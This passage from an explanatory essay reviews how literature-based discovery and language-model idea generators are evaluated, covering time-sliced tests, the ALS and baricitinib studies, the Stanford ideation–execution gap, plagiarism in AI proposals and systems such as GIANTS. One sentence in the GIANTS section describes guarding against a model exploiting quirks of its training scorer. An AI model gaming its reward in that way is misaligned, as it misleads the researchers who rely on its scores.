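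Embeddings also vary with the mixture of texts used to train them, as Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026) point out in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*. A material's rank may therefore partly reflect which journals the developers included.

### Testing a ranking against the past

Developers need a way to compare these scores without running thousands of experiments. At first they mostly checked whether a new system could rediscover Swanson's links, but there are only a handful of those, and everybody knows the answers. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) objects that this shrinks the field of discovery drastically. In 2009 Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt proposed a broader test, now called time-sliced evaluation:

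1. Choose a cutoff year and set aside everything published after it.
2. Run the system on the earlier literature and rank the pairs that have not yet appeared together.
3. Count how many of the top pairs appear together in the later literature.

Tshitoyan and colleagues repeated this with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018, taking the top 50 materials each time. On average, these were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were only three times as likely as a random material with a calculated band gap, which most good thermoelectrics have. Much of the eightfold advantage therefore reflects something any specialist knows, that good thermoelectrics usually have a band gap.

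Of the top five predictions from the 2009 run, one, CuGaTe2, appeared in print in 2012 and is among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two others about eight or nine years after the program could have identified them. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, perhaps because they contain expensive or toxic elements. The test scored these two as failures, though they might be excellent thermoelectrics.

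Anubhav Jain, who worked on the study, told Berkeley Lab that the algorithm could identify "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". But a time-sliced test counts a prediction as correct only if people went on to study it. A program therefore scores well by guessing where scientists were already heading, and those guesses are least useful to scientists because they would have got there anyway.

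### Predicting the scientists

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, provide the best evidence on how much of a good score comes from predicting what scientists will study instead of how nature works. They built a network that links each article to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions, and then simulated random walks through it. A walk might go from "ferroelectric" to an article about ferroelectrics, to one of its authors, to another article by that author, and to a material mentioned there. If many walks from "ferroelectric" reach a material, people who work on ferroelectrics are likely to think of it.

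Their system used only who wrote the articles and which materials and properties appeared together in them, ignoring nearly all the rest of the text. On the same test with energy-related materials, it was still about twice as precise as Tshitoyan and colleagues' embeddings. In predicting new uses for about 4,000 approved drugs against 100 diseases, it was 43% more precise than a version that used research content alone. It could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest, 40% published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material within a year.

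Information about authors accounted for only part of the advantage. A version that tracked materials but not authors also outperformed the embeddings, perhaps because it left out many irrelevant words. But if a program can double its score while using less of the papers' scientific content, the score is a poor measure of scientific insight.

The COVID-19 results are the most striking and the easiest to misread. Between 36% and 38% of the system's top drug and vaccine predictions from the start of 2020 had entered clinical trials by the end of that year, compared with 10% of the embeddings' top predictions. But the test counted a prediction as correct if a trial began, whatever the trial found. Hydroxychloroquine would therefore count as a correct prediction, even though trials found that it didn't help COVID-19 patients.

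Sourati and Evans also ran their method in reverse. They combined a plausibility score from word embeddings with a measure of how far a material is from the people who study a property, and balanced the two with a parameter, β. At −1 the program selects the materials most familiar to those people, at 0 it ranks by plausibility alone, and at 1 it selects the most remote materials. Positive values produce what Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses, which look sound but nobody is well placed to think of.

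As β increased, scientists were less likely to publish the proposals, and took longer to publish the ones they did. The proposals' scientific promise usually held up until β was near 0.4, and Sourati and Evans recommend values of 0.2 to 0.3. If they are right, good hypotheses are going unexplored in the gaps between research communities, as Swanson suspected. Sourati and Evans could not use publication to measure promise, because the method looks for hypotheses that people won't publish. Instead, they used physical theory for the materials and networks of interacting proteins for the diseases, and could do so for only about 45% of the properties. No laboratory tested the alien proposals, so the evidence for their promise also comes from predictions.

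Later benchmarks are meant to fix weaknesses in time-sliced evaluation. *Dyport* (2023) weights each new link by how much it influenced later research, so that trivial links count for less. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 177 hypotheses about diabetes that first appeared in 2024, all from highly ranked journals. Both benchmarks favour important findings, but they still measure importance by the attention findings get from scientists. *BioVerge* also gives the model both concepts, leaving it only to propose how they are related. It therefore doesn't test the choice of which two things to connect, which is most of the difficulty in open discovery.

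### Why rare truths defeat good rankers

Even a fair test can make a ranking look more useful than it is, because nearly all candidate links are false. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 candidate links are true. A program flags 90% of the true links and only 1% of the false ones, which would be excellent performance. It therefore flags 9 true links and about 1,000 false ones. A scientist who tests them all will find that fewer than 1% are true.

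In general, if a fraction p of the candidates are true, the program flags a share s of the true ones and a share f of the false ones, then the share of flagged pairs that are true is:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. Raising s from 90% to 100% would add one true link. For half of the flagged pairs to be true, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because this program classifies about 99% of all pairs correctly, while one that rejected every pair would classify about 99.99% correctly.

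The program is still very useful if tests are quick and cheap, because it cuts the number of tests per true link from 10,000 to about 112. That is manageable for a laboratory that can run a hundred assays in an afternoon, but nobody can run 112 clinical trials to find one drug that works.

Preiss and colleagues measured how rare hits are. They generated candidate links from articles published from 2000 to 2005 and checked them against 98,747 new pairs from 2006 to 2010. They counted a pair as new knowledge if at least two of three language-analysis programs extracted it from the later articles.

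| How the program decides that two terms are related | Candidate pairs | Found in later articles | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both occur in the same abstract | 14.6 billion | 25,089 | 1 in 582,000 |
| Both occur in the same title | 787 million | 68,393 | 1 in 11,500 |
| SemRep extracts a statement linking them | 198 million | 74,508 | 1 in 2,650 |
| A grammatical parser links them | 74 million | 60,120 | 1 in 1,240 |

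Analysing the language clearly helps, but the comparison overstates how much, because the same programs also produced the list of correct answers. The rates are also for complete lists, before any ranking. The excellent ranker from the example above would flag about two million of SemRep's 198 million candidate pairs, and 3% of those flagged would appear in later articles. Some of the rest might also be true, but nobody would know which.

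Preiss and colleagues think a user could review everything the language-based methods produce. For SemRep, the median was 1,734 candidates per term. At a minute each, reviewing that many for a single disease would take about 29 hours, and half of all terms connected to anything have a list at least that long.

### From kinases to ALS

The solution is to test predictions in a laboratory and report how many were tested. Two of the best-known attempts used software from IBM. In 2014 Scott Spangler of IBM, working with biologists at Baylor College of Medicine, looked for kinases that act on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. The program compared kinases by the words in abstracts that mentioned them and linked similar ones in a network. It then spread the label "acts on p53" through the network from the kinases already known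 to do so.

Tests on older literature went well, but the team could then say only that ongoing experiments suggested some of the top-ranked kinases might act on p53. A follow-up in 2018 reported six likely p53 kinases. The researchers studied one of them, NEK2, in detail and showed that it modifies p53 in cells and inhibits it. The ranked list had led to a real biological finding, which might interest a drug company.

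People chose the protein, supplied the known examples and did all the laboratory work. The experiments suggest that the top of the list was rich in real p53 kinases. But the human genome has more than 500 kinase genes, and the team tested only a small selection, so the experiments don't show how many p53 kinases the ranking missed.

In *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research* (2017), Bakkar, Kovalik and colleagues used IBM Watson in a similar way to study amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Mutations in 11 RNA-binding proteins were already linked to the disease. Watson ranked 1,467 other RNA-binding proteins by how closely abstracts about them resembled abstracts about those 11.

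The team first ran a time-sliced test, giving Watson only literature published by the end of 2012. Over the next few years, researchers found ALS mutations in four more of these proteins, which Watson had ranked 1st, 50th, 89th and 165th out of 1,439. Because the method ranks proteins by their similarity to known ones, it does badly with unusual cases. When the team hid each of the 11 known proteins in turn, most ranked near the top, but angiogenin came 713th because little of what was written about it resembled the literature on the others.

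They then compared the top ten proteins from the full ranking in tissue from ALS patients and from people without the disease. They report that eight of the ten were altered. Three of those eight already had a published connection to ALS, so the fairer figure is five successes among seven new predictions. Three proteins from the bottom of the list showed no change, and the other 1,454 were not tested.

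To judge the five successes out of seven, we need to know what share of proteins would have passed if the team had picked them at random. ALS does a lot of damage, and many proteins might look different in tissue from someone who has died of it. If 20% of RNA-binding proteins would pass, luck would produce five or more successes out of seven about once in 200 tries. If half would pass, it would happen nearly one time in four. Bakkar and colleagues acknowledge that the true share is unknown. The three controls don't settle the question, because they came from the extreme low end of the ranking, and even if half of all low-ranked proteins were altered, all three would look normal one time in eight. Testing a few proteins drawn at random from the whole list would have been more informative.

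The standard for success was also fairly lenient. A protein passed if it differed significantly in at least two assays, even if the differences were in opposite directions. For example, staining for the protein NUPL2 was stronger in ALS tissue, but another method found less of it in the spinal cord. A protein can also change because of the disease without helping to cause it.

Even so, this is one of the cleanest tests in the field. People defined the problem and chose the examples, but they started at the top of the ranking instead of picking their favourites, and they reported the failures. During the study, another group independently published similar evidence for Caprin-1, one of the five successes.

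### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Baricitinib is the field's best clinical result. In January 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, searched its knowledge graph for approved drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) is the company's own account of the work, which took 48 hours.

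Software first extracted about 40,000 relationships from recent papers on coronaviruses and added them to the graph. A query then returned 556 human proteins associated with the infection. The scientists noticed a small cluster involved in endocytosis, the process by which cells take in outside material, which the virus might use to enter them. They expanded the network around endocytosis, and then around inflammation, because an overactive immune response was harming many of the sickest patients. Finally, they searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both endocytosis and inflammation.

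The query returned 16 drugs. Nine of them bound the relevant endocytosis enzymes too weakly to work at normal doses. The scientists reviewed the other seven by hand, estimating how much of each would reach its targets in a patient, and chose baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. They published the proposal in February.

The work was closer to Swanson's use of Arrowsmith than to a machine making a discovery. The software retrieved and organised the evidence, while people thought of combining two mechanisms and chose the drug. Smith and colleagues write that the work involved "considerable guidance" from human intuition and knowledge.

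Randomised trials then tested the drug:

- **ACTT-2** gave 1,033 hospital patients the antiviral remdesivir, with or without baricitinib. Those on baricitinib recovered about a day sooner. They also had about a third fewer deaths, though that difference could have been chance.
- **COV-BARRIER** added baricitinib or a placebo to standard care, which for most patients included steroids. Of 764 patients on baricitinib, 62 died, compared with 100 of 761 on placebo.
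- **ACTT-4** compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone, both alongside remdesivir. The organisers stopped it early because it was unlikely to find a difference.
- **RECOVERY** was much the largest, with 8,156 patients. According to the review *Antivirals in COVID-19*, baricitinib reduced deaths within 28 days by 13%.

*Baricitinib for the Management of SARS-CoV-2-Infected Patients* (Manoharan and Lee, 2022) pooled four randomised trials and estimated that the drug reduced deaths by 26%, with a plausible range of 6% to 42%. The benefit is moderate but real, and even a drug that prevents one COVID death in eight is valuable.

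It is less clear that baricitinib keeps the virus out of cells, which was the new part of the computer's proposal. Doctors already knew that the drug reduces inflammation. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a critical review from September 2026, recounts how laboratory experiments later confirmed that the drug acts on the endocytosis enzymes. But the trials measured recovery and survival, and an anti-inflammatory effect could explain both. Steroids save lives in severe COVID-19 without blocking the virus. Tofacitinib, a related arthritis drug that was not among the 16, also reduced death and respiratory failure in a trial of 289 patients. The prediction that patients would benefit came true, but perhaps because of the anti-inflammatory effect, which a rheumatologist could have suggested without a knowledge graph.

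*Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19* reports that a follow-up letter shortlisted baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib as drugs that might fight both the virus and the inflammation. The researchers preferred baricitinib, partly for its once-daily dose and tolerable side effects. Ruxolitinib later failed to help patients in a placebo-controlled trial of 432 people. One success and one failure in large trials is a good record for drug discovery, but two drugs are far too few to estimate a hit rate.

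Other groups were making lists too. Smith and colleagues describe one that used a knowledge graph to propose 41 approved drugs for COVID-19. By mid-2021, steroids from that list had shown some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally had not. Smith and colleagues knew of no randomised trials of the rest. With so many lists, at least one was likely to contain a drug that worked, and people naturally remember that list.

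### The field's record

By October 2021 a publications database listed 1,928 works on literature-based discovery. The roughly 25 hypotheses that Smalheiser and colleagues counted amount to about one for every 77 of these publications, and most came from people who study the method, not from scientists who needed an answer. The count leaves out most work in companies and in materials science. Still, the field spends nearly all its effort on methods rather than results, which raises the question Ronald Kostoff, the lead author of the sceptical Navy review, used as the title of a 2008 book chapter: "Where is the discovery in literature-based discovery?"

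Smalheiser and colleagues blame the lack of uptake mainly on circumstances. Developers present their work at informatics meetings, which the biologists who might use it don't attend. Medical training doesn't teach students to search systematically for hypotheses, the tools are awkward, and no program has become part of daily work the way Google Scholar has. They also credit literature-based discovery with the underlying strategy of the whole field of drug repurposing, which seems too generous. Sildenafil became a treatment for erectile dysfunction because men in a heart disease trial reported a side effect, and doctors were finding new uses for old drugs long before 1986.

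Scientists may ignore the tools because the lists are mostly wrong or obvious, and the base rates support this explanation for open searches across all of medicine. In the kinase and ALS studies, however, much of what the teams tested from the top of their lists held up. Both studies asked a narrow question about one family of proteins, where true answers were probably fairly common and a test took days or weeks instead of years. Literature-based discovery seems to work best when a specialist has already narrowed the search to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates and can quickly check the first ten.

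Recent work has added little to this evidence. The September 2026 review still presents baricitinib, proposed in early 2020, as one of the clearest examples of AI-assisted repurposing. Most of the newer laboratory tests involve systems built on language models, such as Co-Scientist, which can generate a whole hypothesis and the arguments for it.

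## How language models generate research ideas, and how the ideas fare

Arrowsmith gave its users lists of words and left them to work out what each connection might mean. A language model can write a hypothesis, argue for it and plan an experiment to test it. It also picks up far more of what a paper reports than a program that matches title words. Ideas from language models are therefore a fairer test of how much reading can contribute to science. They are also harder to judge, because a well-written proposal can look good even if the idea would not work.

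The most careful evidence comes from two studies by the same three researchers at Stanford. Experts only read the ideas in the first study, while other researchers spent months carrying them out in the second. All the ideas concerned prompting, or finding better instructions to give a language model. One person can finish a prompting project in a few months with little computing power, so the team could test dozens.

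### From papers to proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built a simple idea generator around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It covered seven topics, such as reducing social bias and improving factual accuracy. For each topic it worked roughly like this:

1. The model searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and collects up to 120 papers. It scores them for relevance, for whether they report computer experiments, and for how likely they are to inspire new projects.
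2. It writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas. The prompts include some example ideas, the abstracts of ten highly ranked papers chosen at random, and the titles of the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them.
3. A smaller program turns each idea into a vector and discards it if its cosine similarity to an earlier idea is above 0.8.
4. The model expands the remaining ideas into full proposals, each with a method, an experiment plan and a fallback plan.
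5. The proposals compete in a five-round tournament. In each round the model compares pairs of proposals with similar scores so far, and the better one gains a point.
6. The model searches for similar papers and discards any proposal that closely matches one.

The plan was to generate far more ideas than any person could and then find the few excellent ones. But only about 200 of every 4,000 seed ideas remained after the third step. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas until the total levelled off, so another 4,000 would have added little. Arrowsmith had the opposite problem of producing more candidates than anyone could check.

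The best ideas were also hard to identify. Si and colleagues tested the ranking method on 1,200 submissions to a machine learning conference, rewritten as proposals, and it chose the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs. But it distinguished the best-rated ideas in their own study from the worst-rated only 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experts were only slightly better at predicting each other's ratings, at 56.1%. Proposals written from finished papers may be easier to rank because the researchers have already dropped whatever didn't work.

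### The ideas on paper

The team paid 49 language researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days, and matched each idea with a generated one on the same topic. The lead author picked a third group by hand from the generated ideas. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and in a small check, experts could not tell the human ideas from the generated ones. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

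| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas were rated significantly more novel than the human ideas in all three of the team's statistical tests, but the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance. When a person chose among the generated ideas, the overall score rose by about half a point, roughly three times the gap between the human ideas and the ones the model ranked highest. As with Arrowsmith, the quality of the results depended a good deal on who went through the output.

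The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea only after joining the study. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, close to the middle.

Reviewers also cared much more about excitement and novelty than about feasibility. An idea's overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with its score for excitement, 0.73 with novelty and under 0.1 with feasibility. This probably helped the AI ideas, which reviewers often criticised for vague methods, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions. Although the prompt had asked for feasible ideas, one proposal involved retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, which would have needed a great many expensive chips.

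### What happened when people carried them out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 43 of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and hid their source. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers, who also didn't know which ideas were the model's, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

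| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ones. On all four measures, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. Si and colleagues call this drop in scores between reading a proposal and seeing its results the ideation–execution gap.

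The AI ideas finished with lower average scores than the human ones, but the study does not establish that they were worse. When the team counted each idea once, none of the final differences was statistically significant. If all 181 reviews are treated as separate data points, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But each paper had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same paper are not independent. It is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their earlier lead.

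Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. Before anyone carried them out, the 24 AI ideas had an average effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. If they scored higher only because their first reviewers happened to be generous, a second set of reviewers would have scored them about half a point lower without seeing any experiments, which is less than half of the fall.

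The changes researchers made while carrying out the ideas explain little of it. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. The one clear difference was that six AI proposals called for human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Reviewers of one such proposal had been excited by its plan to recruit native speakers and cultural experts, and a later reviewer marked the finished paper down for lacking them. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result.

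The biggest change was in the information reviewers had. Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and many assumed it would when they scored it, whereas reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" worked little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the papers also noticed missing comparisons with simpler methods, poorly chosen measures of success and high computing requirements. Several of these faults were already in the proposals, so a more careful reader might have caught them. But finding out that a method barely helped took either an experiment or an accurate forecast.

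Scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores only weakly. Among the AI ideas, those that had excited reviewers most even tended to excite them less once the results were in. This is a good reason to discount ratings of untested ideas, including the novelty scores that experts gave Co-Scientist.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, explain why a finished idea can be hard to tell from an untested one. An idea has usually changed in response to experiments and further reading by the time it is published, but the published paper leaves out most of that history. They compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Access to a literature search did not solve the problem.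 Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge could not tell which.

The execution study covers only prompting projects, and one model produced all the AI ideas. The gap could be larger or smaller in other fields, where an experiment might take years. Still, few studies test this many machine-made ideas alongside human ones, so this one deserves more weight than the many that only collect ratings.

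### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the execution study with one of those. The closest study is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares written proposals rather than executed projects. It gave six language models the computing literature up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, including code generation and automated research. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

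Eleven reviewers rated 96 of the proposals and 96 papers from 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. The best of the models, the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but 9 points lower for expected success. Its scores are based on only 16 proposals.

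The Stanford reviewers had preferred the AI ideas at this stage, but they were comparing them with ideas that people had produced in ten days for $300. Here the AI ideas were compared with ideas that had already become papers, which is a harder test. The blinding also largely failed, because reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, although they labelled 39% of the human papers that way too.

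Zhong and colleagues also checked how often the proposals anticipated what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. Few of the papers shared even a problem with any proposal, but the proposals matched problems, and the reasons for studying them, much more often than methods. For example, one 2026 paper adapted a model to changing surroundings by updating a small set of added parameters. A proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and had it look up stored past observations. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap, which fits the earlier finding that models soon repeat themselves.

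*HindSight* (2026) also uses later publications as the ground truth for ideas generated from earlier knowledge. Both tests share the usual weakness of time-sliced evaluation, and in *IdeaTaste* the model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, got the worst reviews. But reviewers rated proposals that matched no paper 26 points below human papers for expected success, compared with 15 points below for proposals that did match one, so the unmatched proposals did not seem to be good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Nobody carried out any of these proposals, so the ratings are again based only on reading.

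Replacing the reviewers with language models would make such tests much cheaper, but *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports that 14 models used as judges persistently disagreed with active researchers, especially about feasibility. The paper draws on more than 6,000 blind comparisons by those researchers. The Stanford reviewers' overall scores were also least informative about feasibility.

### Old ideas in new words

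A high novelty score means little if the reviewers haven't read the paper that already contains the idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Of these, 36 were newly generated proposals from the Stanford generator, and the rest were showcase examples from the Stanford study and from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

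The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matches existing work point by point. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the people who wrote the suspected sources to check every score of 4 or 5. These source authors confirmed 12 cases of plagiarism, or 24% of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors in another six cases, and counting those would bring the total to 36%.

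One confirmed case was a showcase proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty. Reviewers in the Stanford study had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either group. Its method followed a 2023 paper step by step, with a "resonance graph" in place of a "weighted adjacency matrix".

The generator's last step should have caught such cases, but it removes only about 1% of proposals. The main difficulty is finding the source. Gupta and Pruthi had another model write deliberate copies of published work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 89% of the time when they showed it the original paper, but only 51% of the time when it had to search for the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies they submitted.

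The 24% figure is an uncertain estimate of how often machines plagiarise. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which Gupta and Pruthi admit may have biased them. Source authors gave a verdict on 18 of the accusations and lowered six to a score below 4, although they had some reason to want the credit. The most serious problem is that nobody put human proposals through the same search. Reviewers in the Stanford study had also complained that some human ideas only applied existing techniques to a new problem. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate could also be higher, because the experts had limited time to look.

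*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues more broadly that language models reproduce parts of their training text, and that users cannot reliably tell whether a passage is a new synthesis or a paraphrase of one source. On this view, borrowing without credit results from how the models generate text, regardless of anyone's intentions. However, the evidence it cites is about wording, and it offers only an expectation that the same holds for ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's experts, who were looking for plagiarism, still judged 16 of the 50 documents mostly or completely original.

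A restated idea is useless as a discovery, though it may well be true and is perhaps more likely to work than a new one. A researcher who doesn't recognise it could spend months repeating somebody else's project.

### Back to explicit links between papers

One way to tackle both problems is to make a model show which papers an idea comes from. Several newer systems do this. The links they draw resemble Swanson's, but are based on findings and arguments instead of shared words. Their developers mostly had people or other models judge the output, or compared it with later papers, rather than running new experiments.

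Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, HypER, to follow chains of medical papers. In a valid chain, each paper cites the one before and builds on its findings. A larger model assembled the chains by starting with a paper about a clinical trial, reading papers published in the next two years that cited it, choosing one that depended closely on it, and repeating the process from that paper. The team then replaced papers in some chains with unrelated ones and trained HypER to find where the reasoning failed.

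Training raised HypER's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by an average of 22 percentage points. But the larger model had supplied the answers counted as correct, and it agreed with human judgment on only 63% of a sample of links. The hypotheses improved less, with a score for how well the evidence supports them rising from 0.305 to 0.327. Human experts, including clinicians, rated their feasibility and impact above 3.5 out of 5, which is encouraging, but these ratings have the same weakness as the Stanford ones.

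In *BIODISCO*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) combine a medical knowledge graph with searches for recent articles, and use further copies of the language model to criticise and revise each hypothesis. In one test they gave the system pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases that later papers had linked, and hid those papers. A language model judged whether each hypothesis implied a positive or negative link, and the direction matched the published finding in 82% to 90% of cases. Guessing would be right about half the time, because this was closed discovery and every pair really was related. Nine biomedical researchers also rated the system's output.

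*FIG-MAC* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of nearly 27,000 AI papers that can link a solution in one paper to a question it might inspire in another, even if neither paper cites the other. It reports that its hypotheses scored 31.8% higher on novelty than those of the best competing system. The score comes from a formula applied to text vectors, which favours hypotheses that differ from older papers but resemble recent ones, and the second criterion is odd for a measure of novelty. A language model rated the hypotheses' quality. Neither the formula nor the ratings can show that a hypothesis is right.

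*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turned Swanson's exercise into a training task. A model receives summaries of two papers and has to predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. The team made about 17,000 examples from papers in eight fields, then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, into GIANTS-4B. The model writes eight candidate insights, and training makes it more likely to produce insights like those closest to the real one. One language model scored closeness during training and a different one scored the final test, to make it harder for GIANTS-4B to succeed just by exploiting quirks of the model that scored its training.

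Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75 out of 10, which roughly means it had the right topic but missed the central contribution. The much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. GIANTS-4B scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro and improved even in fields where it had no training examples. Two doctoral students also scored 60 of the insights, and their scores agreed fairly well with the model judge's (rank correlation 0.76).

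This is good evidence that practice can make a model better at combining findings. But the test doesn't measure whether the model can choose which papers to combine, because a language model that had read the later paper picked the two sources. This is much as if someone had handed Swanson the fish-oil and Raynaud's articles together. The later papers in the test date from after July 2023, and Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its original training data may have included many of them. Like other time-sliced tests, this one gives no credit for a good idea that differs from the published one.

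Theorizer, the system that Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) present in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, works with many more papers at a time. It used 13,744 papers, mostly about AI, to produce theories that typically contain one or two laws each. A law might be that a particular change to a model improves a certain kind of result, and each law includes the conditions under which it should hold. For each question, Theorizer finds up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results from each, and has the language model GPT-4.1 write theories that account for them and then revise each theory. For comparison, the team also had GPT-4.1 write theories from memory. With both methods, they asked for accurate theories in some runs and novel ones in others, producing 2,856 theories in all.

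They tested the laws against papers from the second half of 2025, which were not among the system's sources. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote roughly five specific predictions for each law, then judged whether other people's experiments in those papers supported or contradicted them.

| What the team asked for | Laws with any later evidence | Evidence that supported them | GPT-4.1's own estimate that they were true |
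|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate laws, from memory | 45% | 88% | 79% |
| Accurate laws, from papers | 51% | 90% | 83% |
| Novel laws, from memory | 4% | 34% | 67% |
| Novel laws, from papers | 16% | 61% | 76% |

Reading the papers made a great deal of difference to the novel laws but little to the accurate ones. When the team repeatedly asked the same question, the theories the model generated from memory were soon all duplicates, while those based on papers stayed more varied. Some of the advantage may come from newer information, because the papers ran up to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's knowledge stopped a year earlier.

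The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a cautious law may only restate a trend that most researchers would expect to continue. Jansen and colleagues also note that scientists often leave negative results unpublished, which makes contradictions harder to find. For roughly one in ten of the novel laws based on papers, later evidence was mostly supportive. Most of the others are still untested. GPT-4.1 slightly underestimated the accuracy of its cautious laws and greatly overestimated the accuracy of its novel ones, so its estimates would be a poor guide to which of the untested laws are worth testing.

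## Predicting the result of an experiment from text

GPT-4.1 could write new scientific laws, but its confidence poorly predicted which ones later evidence would support. The Stanford reviewers also had trouble predicting from a proposal whether a method would work. A system that could predict experimental results would let a laboratory with a thousand hypotheses and enough money for ten tests choose the ten most likely to succeed. If the predictions were reliable enough, the laboratory could skip some experiments.

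A laboratory that uses predictions to choose ten tests out of a thousand only needs them to rank good candidates above bad ones, and the tests will expose most of the mistakes. But to skip a test, it needs to know how likely that particular prediction is to be right, because nothing will correct it later. Predicting results is also the most obvious way for a non-agentic system to take over some of the work of testing, because it requires no action in the world.

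### Four comparisons with real results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success on BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts in a neuroscience journal. Experts rewrote each abstract so that it reported a different finding but still made sense, and test-takers had to pick the original. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Guessing would score 50%. The human score rose to 66.2% when the team counted only answers from people who rated their own expertise on the topic most highly.

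The team calculated how probable each version was according to the model and counted the more probable one as its answer. The models did not explain their choices. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. All of them did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

Social scientists have tried the more ambitious task of predicting the size of an effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary Americans, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and asked how these people would respond. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each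 effect.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects in a working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain the result. Accuracy was lower for 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, but pooled expert forecasts were no better on those.

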